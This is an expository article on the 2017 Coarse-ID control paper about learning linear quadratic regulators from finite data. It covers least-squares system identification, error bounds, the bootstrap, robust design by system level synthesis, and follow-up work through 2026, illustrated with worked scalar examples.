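# Dean and Coauthors on the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator

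## Controlling a linear system with unknown dynamics before October 2017

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard problem in control theory, in which the goal is to steer a linear system while minimizing the long-run average of a quadratic cost. If the engineer knows the system's equations, the problem has an exact solution, available since about 1960. If not, the engineer has to estimate them from experiments, and the quality of the controller depends on the amount of data. In October 2017, Sarah Dean, Horia Mania, Nikolai Matni, Benjamin Recht and Stephen Tu released *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, which presents a method for when the equations are unknown and a bound on the extra cost of the resulting controller. Sample complexity is the amount of data needed to reach a given performance with a given probability.

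Some of the interest in the question came from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that uses past data to choose actions. It had produced striking results in games, and researchers wanted a simple problem to help them understand its algorithms. Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019), in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*, give this as the motive for much of the recent work on the sample complexity of LQR.

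### The problem when the dynamics are known

The state x(t) is a list of numbers that describes the system at time step t. For a room full of servers it could hold the temperature of each machine, counted as a deviation from the target. The input u(t) is what the controller sets, such as the power of each fan. Random disturbances w(t), the noise, enter at every step. The dynamics are the rule that produces the next state:

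x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

The matrix A describes how the state evolves with no input, and B describes the effect of the input. The noise has mean zero and is independent from one step to the next. The controller observes x(t) before it sets u(t), so it can react to disturbances.

The cost at each step is x(t)ᵀQ x(t) + u(t)ᵀR u(t). The first term penalizes distance from the target and the second penalizes effort, and the engineer chooses the matrices Q and R to balance the two. The goal is to minimize the average cost per step over an infinitely long run, and J* is the lowest achievable average.

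To find the best controller, suppose that being in state x adds xᵀPx to all future cost, for some matrix P not yet known. The best input now is the u that minimizes the immediate cost plus the future cost of the state it leads to:

xᵀQx + uᵀRu + (Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu)

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = K* x, where the optimal gain is

K* = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

Substituting this u back into the sum has to return xᵀPx, and that requirement is the Riccati equation:

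P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

Standard linear algebra routines solve it. So the best controller, out of all the rules that could use the whole history of the system, is one fixed matrix multiplied by the current state. The noise raises the cost but has no effect on K*. (Many texts write u = −Kx, which flips the sign of the gain.)

Under any fixed gain K, the closed loop (the system together with its controller) follows x(t+1) = (A + BK) x(t) + w(t). It is stable if every eigenvalue of A + BK has magnitude below 1. Otherwise disturbances persist or grow, the state grows without bound, and in general so does the average cost. The Riccati equation can have several solutions, and the right one is the P whose gain stabilizes the closed loop. This solution exists if some controller can stabilize the system and every unstable motion affects the cost.

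Few real systems are exactly linear, but Recht (2018) defends LQR as a test case in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* because engineers work hard to make systems respond linearly over their working range, and because a complicated method that fails on a simple problem probably has a flaw.

### Treating the estimate as the truth

The formula for K* needs A and B. The obvious way to estimate them is to apply random inputs, record the states, and choose the Â and B̂ that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors ‖x(t+1) − Âx(t) − B̂u(t)‖². The engineer then solves the Riccati equation with Â and B̂ in place of A and B. Designing as though the fitted model were exact is called certainty equivalence, and the resulting controller is called the certainty-equivalent, or nominal, controller. According to Gevers's historical survey *Identification for Control* (2005), the prevailing practice from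 1965 to the late 1980s was to keep identification and control design as two separate steps.

A system with one state and one input is enough to show how it can go wrong. (The arithmetic is our own illustration and comes from none of the papers.) Let a = 1.01 and b = 1, with a state cost of 0.001 and an input cost of 1. Left alone, the state grows by one percent a step. The Riccati equation reduces to a quadratic,

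p² − 0.0211p − 0.001 = 0

whose positive root is p ≈ 0.0439. The optimal gain is then −1.01 × 0.0439 / 1.0439 ≈ −0.042, and the closed loop multiplies the state by 1.01 − 0.042 ≈ 0.968 at each step. The system is stable.

Suppose the engineer knows b but estimates a as 0.95. The same calculation then gives a gain of about −0.009. With this gain, the closed-loop coefficient is 0.941 on the fitted model, which is comfortably stable, but 1.001 on the real system, so the state grows. The table also includes an error of the same size in the other direction and lists average costs for noise of variance 1.

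| Estimate of a | Gain | Closed loop on the fitted model | Closed loop on the true system | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (correct) | −0.042 | 0.968 | 0.968 | 0.044 |
| 0.95 | −0.009 | 0.941 | 1.001 | unbounded |
| 1.07 | −0.142 | 0.868 + 0.060 = 0.928 | 0.868 | 0.086 |

Overestimating a by 0.06 roughly doubles the cost, while underestimating it by 0.06 makes the cost infinite. The cost function penalizes control effort heavily, and a system that settles by itself needs little control, so an estimate below 1 leads to a very weak controller. The failure is hard to spot at first because, at a factor of 1.001 per step, a deviation takes about 620 steps to double. Recht (2018), in *Coarse-ID Control*, describes the same failure in a cooling problem, where a misjudged mode of the system gets too little cooling because control is heavily penalized.

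This does not make certainty equivalence a bad method in general. In the example, any estimate between about 0.957 and 1.01 gives a stable loop, and so do moderate overestimates. But the 0.957 threshold depends on the true system, which the engineer doesn't know, so the engineer can't tell from the data whether a given estimate is above it, or how much data would be enough to find out.

Control theorists had long known that estimation and control interact. Dual control optimizes the two jointly, because an input that disturbs the system also provides information about it. Gevers reports that this problem was computationally intractable even in the simplest cases. Adaptive control instead changes the controller's parameters as data arrives. Self-tuning regulators, for example, refit the model and update the controller while the system runs. But a controller that changes at every step makes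 the closed loop nonlinear, so its stability is very hard to analyse.

### Guarantees in the limit and guarantees from finite data

Researchers in adaptive control had proved consistency, stability and optimality results for linear systems in discrete time, but most of these results were asymptotic, meaning that they describe what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity. Consistency, for instance, means that the estimates converge to the true values. In the scalar example, it implies that the estimate of a will eventually stay above 0.957, after which certainty equivalence is safe, but it does not establish whether this takes 20 observations or 20,000.

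A finite-sample guarantee has the form "after N experiments, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε", with a formula that connects N, δ and ε. An engineer can use it to decide when to stop experimenting. According to Matni and colleagues, work on identification and adaptive control before the 2000s produced few such guarantees, and the early ones had bounds that grew exponentially with the order of the system. Little had changed by November 2017, when Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis, in *Optimism-Based Adaptive Regulation of Linear-Quadratic Systems*, described finite-time results for one major class of adaptive methods as few and subject to important restrictions.

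Researchers in the 1990s made a different kind of progress, on which model errors matter for control. Gevers gives a continuous-time example of a model that describes a system badly but is good enough for a particular controller. The true system has transfer function 1/(s + 1), and the model is 1/s. A constant input makes the model's output grow forever, while the true system's output levels off. Under feedback with a large gain K, though, the closed loops are K/(s + 1 + K) for the true system and K/(s + K) for the model, which are nearly the same.

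Researchers first used this idea to fit better nominal models, alternating between identification and controller design, but this process did not always converge to a stable closed loop. In the second half of the decade they turned to uncertainty sets, sets of models that should contain the true system, to connect identification with robust control. Robust control designs one controller to work for every system in such a set. Its theory had matured in the 1980s, but its sets did not come from data. Gevers cites an estimate of about 1,500 papers on identification for control after 1991, yet in 2005 he still found no settled view of how best to define an uncertainty set for control. The standard confidence ellipsoid he describes treats the estimation error as normally distributed. The error only approaches that distribution as data accumulates, so the ellipsoid's stated probability is approximate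 for a short experiment.

### The closest earlier results

The first end-to-end guarantee, from data to the performance of an LQR controller, came from computational learning theory. In *PAC Adaptive Control of Linear Systems*, Fiechter (1997) studied a discounted version of the problem, which weights the cost at step t by γᵗ for a discount factor γ below 1. He showed that this problem is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable, meaning that a limited number of experiments gives a near-optimal controller with high probability.

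Dean and colleagues saw serious limits in Fiechter's result. The analysis implicitly assumes that the closed loop is contractive, meaning that without noise the state shrinks at every step. Stability requires only that it shrink in the long run. For example, a closed-loop matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9) is stable, since both eigenvalues are 0.9, yet it can stretch a state by a factor of 1.53 in one step. Many well-behaved controllers would violate this assumption, which is hard to check when the dynamics are unknown.

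Fiechter also solved the control problem for the fitted model as if it were exact, so the design ignored model error. The discount makes matters worse, because the controller that minimizes the discounted cost can fail to stabilize the system. In the scalar system above with γ = 0.8, even if a is known exactly, the optimal gain is about −0.004 and the closed-loop coefficient is 1.006, so the system is unstable. The state grows slowly, and discounting gives almost no weight to the distant costs of that growth. More data would not help, since the model is already exact.

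In *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*, Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2011) studied the average cost with a controller that learns while it runs. They measured regret, which is the total cost over T steps minus T times J*. Their algorithm uses optimism in the face of uncertainty. It maintains a confidence set for A and B, picks the system in the set with the lowest optimal cost, applies that system's optimal controller, and repeats as the set shrinks. If the confidence set in the scalar example ran from 0.95 to 1.07, the optimistic choice would be 0.95, the value that fails. The larger states that follow make later data more informative, which helps correct the mistake.

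They proved that regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average excess cost per step falls like 1/√T. This was the first regret bound for the problem. The algorithm is hard to run because choosing the optimistic system is a non-convex optimization problem, and Dean, Mania and colleagues (2018) noted in *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that no provably efficient way to solve it to the required precision was known. The constant in front of √T also grows exponentially with the dimension of the state, as Ibrahimi, Javanmard and Van Roy (2013) pointed out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for High Dimensional Linear Quadratic Systems*. Later work on regret improved on both points.

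The immediate forerunner dates from July 2017 and shares two authors with the October paper. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Robust Control from Coarse-Grained Identification*, Tu, Boczar and colleagues (2017) studied how well an engineer must identify a system in order to control it. They considered stable systems with one input and one output, and approximated each by a finite impulse response, a list of r numbers that gives the output over r steps, starting with the step at which a unit pulse is applied. The engineer runs repeated experiments with chosen inputs, fits the r numbers by least squares, and bounds the error of the fit in the H-infinity norm, which is the largest factor by which a system can amplify the energy of a signal. Robust control methods take this kind of bound as an input.

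The amount of data needed depends on how the inputs are limited. Suppose σ is the size of the measurement noise and ε is the error allowed. If the energy of the input in each experiment is limited, the total number of time steps grows like σ²r²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. If the input's amplitude is limited at each moment, the total grows like σ²r/ε², because a longer input can then have more total energy. Tu and colleagues also proved lower bounds that match these rates when the true system is a finite impulse response. In their experiments, controllers designed from the fitted models kept the true system stable.

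The July work combines a rough model, a probabilistic bound on its error, and a robust design, which make up most of the October paper's method. However, a finite impulse response cannot describe a system like the scalar example, whose response to a pulse grows instead of fading. The July results also concern robust-control specifications, so they do not establish how close a controller comes to the optimal LQR cost.

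### The October 2017 paper

Dean and colleagues wrote that there was no clean baseline for the control performance achievable from a fixed amount of data. With one, engineers could compare methods and judge whether further experiments were worthwhile. They set out to provide this baseline for LQR with the average cost, including for systems that are unstable without control.

Their method, Coarse-ID control, has three steps. The engineer first fits Â and B̂ by least squares to data from several short experiments. The engineer then finds bounds, ε_A and ε_B, on the estimation errors that hold with high probability. Finally, the engineer designs a controller that stabilizes every system within those bounds, using system level synthesis to turn the design into a tractable optimization problem.

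Dean and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 4 October 2017 and revised it in January and December 2018. The journal *Foundations of Computational Mathematics* received the manuscript in February 2018, accepted it a year later and published it online on 5 August 2019. It appears in volume 20 (2020), pages 633–679.

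## Estimating the system and bounding the error

Coarse-ID control starts with a repeatable experiment. In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, each rollout begins at x(0) = 0 and lasts T steps. At every step the engineer draws the input from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_u² in each component, and records the next state. The noise is also normal, with variance σ_w² in each component. N rollouts give NT transitions, each made up of a state, an input and the next state. Restarting from zero also helps with unstable systems, whose state soon grows too large for the experiment to continue.

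### Least squares with dependent data

Let n be the number of states and p the number of inputs. Write each state and its input side by side as a row of n + p numbers, and stack these rows into a matrix Z. Stack the next states into X and the disturbances into W in the same order. The dynamics become X = ZΘ + W, where Θ holds Aᵀ above Bᵀ. The least-squares estimate of Θ is (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀX, and substituting for X gives its error:

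E = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀW

In a textbook regression the noise is independent of the regressors (the rows of Z), so a statistician can treat Z as fixed and study the randomness in W alone. Independence fails here because the disturbance w(0) is part of x(1), which is a regressor for the next transition, and it affects every later row of the same rollout.

Dean and colleagues left the analysis of the full estimator as an open problem and studied a simpler estimator that keeps only the last transition of each rollout, from x(T−1) to x(T). The state x(T−1) depends on disturbances only up to w(T−2), so it is independent of w(T−1), the noise in the last transition. Since separate rollouts are also independent, the N remaining rows are independent of each other, and Z is independent of W. However, the estimator discards T − 1 of every T transitions.

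### The error bound and its proof

Proposition 1.1 concerns this reduced estimator. Define

G_T = [A^(T−1)B, A^(T−2)B, …, B] and F_T = [A^(T−1), A^(T−2), …, I]

and suppose that N ≥ 8(n + p) + 16 log(4/δ), with natural logarithms. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, both of these inequalities hold:

‖Â − A‖ ≤ 16σ_w / √λ_min(σ_u² G_T G_Tᵀ + σ_w² F_T F_Tᵀ) × √((n + 2p) log(36/δ) / N)

‖B̂ − B‖ ≤ (16σ_w / σ_u) × √((n + 2p) log(36/δ) / N)

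Here ‖·‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. Halving either bound takes four times as many rollouts. The dependence on n and p looks optimal. A and B together have n(n + p) unknown entries and each transition supplies n numbers, so any method needs about n + p transitions.

The proof first separates the scale of the regressors from their randomness. The rows of Z are independent normal vectors, so Z equals a matrix Y of independent standard normal entries multiplied by the square root of the rows' covariance. If Σ_x is the covariance of the state, the error formula then gives

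‖Â − A‖ ≤ ‖YᵀW‖ / (λ_min(YᵀY) × √λ_min(Σ_x))

For the denominator, a standard result on random matrices implies that the smallest singular value of Y is at least √N − √(n + p) − √(2 log(4/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ/4. The condition on N makes this bound at least √N/2, so λ_min(YᵀY) is at least N/4.

The numerator is harder to bound because ‖YᵀW‖ is a maximum over infinitely many pairs of directions. The proof replaces them with a finite grid of at most 9^d points, where d is the combined dimension of the two matrices. The full maximum is at most twice the maximum over the grid. For one pair of directions, the quantity is a sum of N products of independent normal variables, which has mean zero and typical size √N. Summing the failure probabilities over the grid shows that ‖YᵀW‖ is at most 4σ_w √(N d log(36/δ)), again except with probability δ/4. Dividing by N/4 gives the 16 in the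 proposition. The same two steps apply to B, and a union bound over the four events keeps the total probability of failure below δ.

The published statement appears to contain two small slips, neither of which affects the rate. The regressors have n + p components and the noise has n, so d should be 2n + p, not n + 2p as in the proposition. The two values are equal when n = p, and otherwise the difference changes the bound by less than a factor of √2. The regressors also contain x(T−1), so the matrices G and F should be those for T − 1 steps.

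### Why unstable systems are easier to identify

The matrices G_T G_Tᵀ and F_T F_Tᵀ are controllability Gramians, which measure how strongly the inputs and the noise can move the state in each direction. The state at time T is G_T times the stacked inputs plus F_T times the stacked disturbances, so the matrix inside λ_min is its covariance. The smallest eigenvalue corresponds to the direction the experiment excites least, where A is hardest to estimate. Noise alone excites every direction because F_T contains the identity, so the inputs do not have to reach all of them, a condition that Fiechter's analysis required. The bound on B does not include the Gramians because the engineer randomizes the inputs directly, and doubling the size of the inputs halves that bound.

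For the scalar system of the previous section (a = 1.01, b = 1), take T = 6, unit variances and 95% confidence. The following figures are our arithmetic. The condition requires at least 87 rollouts. The variance of the state is 2(1 + 1.01² + … + 1.01¹⁰) ≈ 12.6, and the bounds come to

ε_A ≈ 20/√N and ε_B ≈ 71/√N

Using the Gramians for T − 1 steps changes the 20 to 22. If a were 0.5 instead of 1.01, ε_A would be about 44/√N, and if a were 1.5, it would be about 5/√N. When the system amplifies inputs and noise more, the state is larger relative to the noise in a single step, so the estimate of a from a transition is more precise.

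The usual statistical method for dependent data implies the opposite. It relies on the mixing time, roughly how long it takes for a process's starting point to stop mattering, and treats observations that far apart as nearly independent. A stable system mixes more slowly as its spectral radius ρ (the largest magnitude among the eigenvalues of A) approaches 1, and at 1 it stops mixing. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) gives the benchmark this reasoning would produce, a squared error that grows with 1/(1 − ρ). Simulations by Dean and colleagues favour the Gramian account. The error in A fell faster when they lengthened each of six rollouts than when they kept the length fixed and added rollouts.

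### Bounds computed from the data

An engineer cannot evaluate the first inequality of Proposition 1.1, because the Gramians contain the unknown A and B. Proposition 2.4 replaces them with the observed data. It requires independent samples and normal noise, but the states and inputs can have any distribution. If N ≥ n + p, then with probability 1 − δ

E Eᵀ ⪯ σ_w² (√(n + p) + √n + √(2 log(1/δ)))² (ZᵀZ)⁻¹

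The symbol ⪯ means that the left side is no larger than the right in any direction. The result is an ellipsoid around the estimate that is narrow in the directions where the data were informative. In the scalar example, typical data would give about 1.5/√N for a and 4.9/√N for b (our arithmetic), about fourteen times tighter than Proposition 1.1, so much of the first bound's looseness comes from the constants in its proof. Matni and Tu (2019), in *A Tutorial on Concentration Bounds for System Identification*, prove a scalar version for known b with a leading constant of 4 instead of 16, which gives about 2.6/√N here.

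Both propositions still use one transition per rollout. For practical use, Dean and colleagues fit the model to all the data and estimate the error with a parametric bootstrap, which measures how far the estimate would move if the experiment were repeated on a simulated system:

1. Fit Â and B̂ by least squares to all NT transitions.
2. Simulate N new rollouts of length T from the fitted model, with new random inputs and new noise of the same variances.
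3. Fit a second pair of matrices, Ã and B̃, to the simulated data.
4. Record the distances ‖Â − Ã‖ and ‖B̂ − B̃‖.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and take the 100(1 − δ)th percentile of each set of distances as ε_A and ε_B.

The simulation needs σ_u and σ_w, which the engineer knows or estimates. Each percentile gives an error bound with its own confidence level, so at δ = 0.05 a union bound gives only about 90% confidence that both error bounds hold.

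The main test used a system with three states and three inputs, in which each state grows by one percent a step and is weakly linked to its neighbours. With rollouts of six steps and 2,000 bootstrap trials, the ratio of the bootstrap estimate to the true error stayed near 2 over 100 repeated experiments. That ratio is not excessive, since the estimate is a 95th percentile and ought to be well above the typical error. Dean and colleagues also generated two sets of random systems, one with three states and spectral radius 0.9 and the other with six states and spectral radius 1.01, and counted how often the true matrices lay within the bootstrap bounds. They describe these bounds as a good approximation and say that the theoretical bounds would be orders of magnitude larger than the true errors.

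The paper does not prove a finite-sample guarantee for the bootstrap in this setting. It refers to textbooks for general guarantees and recommends the proved bounds for critical systems, where empirical validation is not enough. The bootstrap estimates the fitted model's error by treating that model as the true system, so it depends on the errors around Â and B̂ being similar to the errors around A and B. This similarity is least certain when there are few data, which is also when the engineer most needs a reliable bound.

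### Learning from a single trajectory

An obvious objection to Proposition 1.1 is that nobody would run an experiment of T steps and throw away all but the last. Four months after the paper appeared, Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, answered it for an important class of systems. The team included three of the original authors, Mania, Tu and Recht. They analysed least squares on every transition of one trajectory of length T, for systems without inputs whose spectral radius is at most 1. With d states and Γ_k = I + AAᵀ + … + A^(k−1)(A^(k−1))ᵀ, the Gramian of the noise over k steps, the error is at most

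C / √(T λ_min(Γ_k)) × √(d log(d/δ) + log det(Γ_T Γ_k⁻¹))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a universal constant. The block length k can be any value for which T/k exceeds a constant times the expression under the second root.

The proof divides the trajectory into blocks. The new noise within each block moves the later states by an amount that Γ_k bounds from below, whatever the state at the start of the block. Each block therefore adds information even if the effects of past states never fade, so the proof doesn't require the process to settle into a steady distribution. A larger k gives a larger Gramian but leaves fewer blocks. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, so no other estimator could do much better in the worst case.

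For scalar systems, they also covered instability and found three regimes. The error shrinks like √((1 − |a|)/T) when |a| is clearly below 1, like 1/T when |a| is very close to 1, and exponentially, like 1/|a|^T, when |a| is above 1. A trajectory of the example system with a = 1.01 enters the last regime after about 100 steps.

Rollouts are still necessary for some systems. Suppose two separate states both grow by one percent a step. Their ratio eventually settles, so the system moves in only one direction in a single trajectory, and least squares may never find the true A, however long the trajectory. Restarting from zero gives a different ratio each time. The October paper's analysis is wasteful, but it holds for every A.

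In the scalar example, keeping only the last of the six transitions also wastes less than it appears to. By the usual large-sample formula, using all six would cut the number of rollouts needed for a given precision in a by a factor of about three (our arithmetic) rather than six, because the early states are close to zero and carry little information about a.

### Finite-sample identification up to 2026

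Simchowitz and colleagues conjectured that least squares is optimal for stable systems without the extra logarithmic factors. Jedra and Proutiere (2020) proved this in *Finite-time Identification of Stable Linear Systems*, showing that the number of samples least squares needs matches the known lower bounds up to universal constants.

Optimality of this kind concerns the hardest systems, and a bound can be tight for those and loose for others. Zhou and Tu (2026), in *CLT-Optimal Parameter Error Bounds for Linear System Identification*, found systems for which the best earlier bounds overstate the squared error by a factor as large as the number of states. This happens, for example, when disturbances enter mainly through a few directions. Their new bound on the expected squared error, summed over all entries of A, is close to

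tr(Σ_w) tr(Γ̄_T⁻¹) / (NT)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, Σ_w is the covariance of the noise, and Γ̄_T is the average covariance of the state over the T steps. The sum of the eigenvalues of Γ̄_T⁻¹ takes the place of d times the largest one, so a single poorly excited direction no longer determines the whole bound.

One version of the result uses every transition of many rollouts and makes no assumption about stability. This is close to the problem the October paper left open, but Zhou and Tu study systems without control inputs, so they do not estimate B. They also bound the average error, whereas robust design needs a bound that holds with high probability.

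Simpson, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-sample bounds for multi-output system identification*, give such a bound for A and B together, computed from the data. Their proof does not require independent samples. Each disturbance influences later regressors but has mean zero given everything before it, which is enough to control ZᵀW after rescaling by ZᵀZ. The confidence set holds at all times simultaneously, so an engineer can check it repeatedly as data arrive.

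The table compares these bounds for the scalar system with T = 6, unit variances and 95% confidence. The last column gives the number of rollouts needed to bring the bound on the error in a below 0.053, the underestimate at which certainty equivalence stops stabilizing this system. We calculated all the figures ourselves, assuming typical data in every row after the first. For the third row, we also assumed a good choice of the reference matrix that the method requires in advance.

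| Method | Transitions used | Bound for a | Bound for b | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1.1 | last | 20/√N | 71/√N | about 140,000 |
| Proposition 2.4 | last | 1.5/√N | 4.9/√N | about 810 |
| Simpson and colleagues | all | 0.7/√N | 1.6/√N | about 170 |
| Large-sample normal approximation, no guarantee | all | 0.35/√N | 0.8/√N | about 45 |

With many rollouts, the bootstrap would return roughly the values in the last row. A proved bound is now within a factor of about two of those values, so there is much less reason to give up the guarantee than in 2017, at least in this small example. Knowing the system's structure can help even more. In a heat-transfer simulation by Simpson and colleagues, estimating two physical parameters instead of all 35 entries of A and B made the bounds on prediction error about a hundred times smaller.

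Other work has relaxed the assumptions about the system and its noise. *Learning Linear Systems under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) gives least-squares bounds from one trajectory of a stable system when extreme disturbances are far more common than under a normal distribution. Nonlinear systems are harder, and Mania (2020) argued in *The sample complexity of simple reinforcement learning* that they require carefully chosen inputs. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) identifies a class for which random inputs are enough and the error still falls as 1/√T. Progress has been slower where the engineer cannot observe the full state. According to *Symmetric Linear Dynamical Systems are Learnable from Few Observations* (2025), the data required by existing guarantees for that case grows as a high power of the system's size.

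The bootstrap still seems to have no finite-sample guarantee for the errors in Â and B̂. The nearest result, in *Toward Optimal Statistical Inference in Noisy Linear Quadratic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is for the gradient of the cost with respect to the controller, and it holds only as the amount of data goes to infinity.

Some other resampling and calibration methods do have finite-sample coverage. *Signed-Perturbed Sums Estimation of ARX Systems* (2024) randomly flips the signs of residuals to obtain confidence regions with exact coverage for models that predict an output from past outputs and inputs. Simpson and colleagues object that the versions of this method that allow dependent regressors are conservative, apply only to particular models, and can produce regions that exclude the least-squares estimate. In *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems*, Patel, Rayan and Tewari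 (2024) use conformal prediction, which sets the size of an uncertainty region from past prediction errors, to obtain coverage of the true dynamics without assuming a distribution. They designed these regions for robust LQR, so the regions can replace ε_A and ε_B in the next step of the method.

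## The robust controller, its cost guarantee and the simulations

After the first two steps the engineer has Â, B̂, ε_A and ε_B. The third step is to find a controller with a low cost that works for every system within those bounds. Dean and colleagues minimize an upper bound on the worst cost over all such systems, because minimizing the worst cost itself is computationally intractable. Good heuristics exist for the intractable problem, but it is hard to work out how the cost of the resulting controller depends on ε_A and ε_B. Their method uses system level synthesis (SLS), a framework that control theorists first developed for very large systems.

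### Designing the response instead of the controller

Under a fixed gain K, and starting from zero, the state is a sum of past disturbances:

x(t) = w(t−1) + (A + BK) w(t−2) + (A + BK)² w(t−3) + …

K appears in every power, so the cost is not a convex function of K. Even the set of stabilizing gains is not convex. For example, in a two-state system with A = 0, B = I and no noise, the gain with rows (0, 4) and (0, 0) brings the state to zero in two steps, and so does the gain with rows (0, 0) and (4, 0). Their average, with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), doubles the size of the state at every step.

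SLS changes the unknowns. Let Φ_x(k) be the matrix that gives the effect of a disturbance on the state k steps later, and Φ_u(k) the matrix that gives its effect on the input at that moment. For a fixed gain these are (A + BK)^(k−1) and K(A + BK)^(k−1), but the definitions also cover linear controllers that use past states. The dynamics require

Φ_x(1) = I and Φ_x(k+1) = AΦ_x(k) + BΦ_u(k)

These constraints are affine, since they only multiply the unknowns by constants and add them, so the average of two valid responses is also valid. In the two-state example, the averaged response is stable, but a controller with memory produces it and no fixed gain can.

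Conversely, every stable pair of responses that satisfies the constraints comes from some controller. Anderson, Doyle and colleagues (2019), in *System Level Synthesis*, give a short proof for a finite horizon. Stacking the Φ_x(k) gives a block-triangular matrix Φ_x with identity matrices on its diagonal. Φ_x is therefore invertible, and the controller is Φ_u Φ_x⁻¹. In effect, this controller computes the past disturbances from the states and applies the planned response to each one.

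The rest of the argument uses transfer functions, which combine a whole sequence of responses into one function, Φ(z) = Φ(1)/z + Φ(2)/z² + …. Each z on the unit circle corresponds to a frequency. The constraints become

(zI − A)Φ_x − BΦ_u = I

Two norms measure the size of a transfer function. The H2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of all the Φ(k). The H-infinity norm is the largest amplification at any frequency. The resolvent of a matrix M is (zI − M)⁻¹, the transfer function whose terms are I, M, M² and so on. The resolvent of A + BK is therefore the state response under the gain K.

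In the scalar example of the earlier sections (a = 1.01, b = 1), the optimal closed loop multiplies the state by m ≈ 0.968 at each step. Its resolvent has an H2 norm of 1/√(1 − m²) ≈ 4 and an H-infinity norm of 1/(1 − m) ≈ 31. The H-infinity norm is much larger because the effects of a disturbance that always pushes the same way accumulate, while those of random disturbances partly cancel.

The LQR cost is a squared H2 norm. Since disturbances at different times are independent, their cross terms average to zero, and the average cost per step is σ_w² times the square of

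J = ‖ [Q^½ Φ_x ; R^½ Φ_u] ‖_H2

where the semicolon means that one block is stacked on the other. In the design step and its guarantee, Dean and colleagues write J for this norm. It is the square root of the average cost when the noise has variance 1.

### From the fitted model to the true system

Suppose a controller has responses Φ_x and Φ_u on the fitted model, so that (zI − Â)Φ_x − B̂Φ_u = I. Write Δ_A = Â − A and Δ_B = B̂ − B. Substituting the true matrices gives

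(zI − A)Φ_x − BΦ_u = I + Δ̂, where Δ̂ = Δ_A Φ_x + Δ_B Φ_u

On the true system, the responses are therefore Φ_x(I + Δ̂)⁻¹ and Φ_u(I + Δ̂)⁻¹. The extra factor describes a feedback loop. A wrong model causes prediction errors, the controller treats them as additional disturbances, and its reaction to them causes further prediction errors. If the H-infinity norm of Δ̂ is below 1, each round is smaller than the one before, and the total is at most 1/(1 − ‖Δ̂‖) times the original disturbance. The controller then stabilizes the true system, and

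J(true system) ≤ J(fitted model) / (1 − ‖Δ̂‖_H∞)

The engineer does not know Δ̂, but for any weight α between 0 and 1 its norm is at most

‖ [(ε_A/√α) Φ_x ; (ε_B/√(1−α)) Φ_u] ‖_H∞

Requiring this quantity to be at most γ leads to the robust program:

- minimize J(fitted model) / (1 − γ) over γ in [0, 1) and over stable responses Φ_x and Φ_u
- subject to (zI − Â)Φ_x − B̂Φ_u = I
- and ‖ [(ε_A/√α) Φ_x ; (ε_B/√(1−α)) Φ_u] ‖_H∞ ≤ γ

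For a fixed γ, this problem is convex. As γ varies, the optimal value has only one local minimum, so a one-dimensional search can find it. If ε_A and ε_B are valid bounds, any feasible solution stabilizes the true system, even if the solver stops early.

The scalar example shows what the program trades off. Suppose that after 60 rollouts ε_A ≈ 0.046 and ε_B ≈ 0.103, which is roughly what the bootstrap would return. Suppose also that the estimates are exactly right, although the engineer cannot know this. The table compares four fixed gains for noise of variance 1. We calculated the values ourselves, using the best α.

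| Design | Gain | Closed loop | True average cost | Guaranteed limit on the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal gain K* | −0.042 | 0.968 | 0.044 | none |
| Exact worst-case design | −0.128 | 0.883 | 0.078 | 0.15 |
| Robust program | −0.177 | 0.833 | 0.106 | 0.28 |
| Robust program, γ fixed at 0.999 | −0.062 | 0.948 | 0.048 | 48,000 |

The optimal gain has no guarantee because it fails to stabilize some systems within the bounds. The robust program's gain is about four times as large, and its cost is 2.4 times the optimum. Part of the increase comes from requiring robustness, and the rest comes from replacing the worst cost with an upper bound, as the second row shows. Fixing γ just below 1 keeps the stability guarantee but gives no useful bound on the cost. In this example, it produces a nearly optimal controller.

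### The cost guarantee

Theorem 4.1 compares the robust controller with the best controller for the true system. Let Ψ be the H-infinity norm of the resolvent of A + BK*, and define

ζ = (ε_A + ε_B‖K*‖) Ψ

If ζ ≤ 1/5 and the engineer solves the robust program with α = 1/2, then

(J − J*) / J* ≤ 5ζ

where J belongs to the robust controller on the true system and J* to the optimal one. The theorem holds for any method of estimation, as long as the error bounds are valid.

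The proof uses K* as a candidate solution, although the engineer does not know it. On the fitted model, the responses of K* differ from its true responses by a factor whose norm is at most 1/(1 − ζ). It follows that K* satisfies the constraints of the robust program with γ₀ = √2 ζ/(1 − ζ), which is below 1. The program's solution is at least as good as this candidate, so

J ≤ J(fitted model, K*) / (1 − γ₀) ≤ J* / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − ζ)) = J* / (1 − (1 + √2)ζ)

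When ζ is at most 1/5, the last expression is at most (1 + 5ζ)J*. The same argument works if the engineer allows only fixed gains, because K* is a fixed gain.

J is the square root of the average cost, so a small relative error in J becomes about twice as large in the average cost. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) therefore restates the bound for the average cost with a leading constant of 10 instead of 5.

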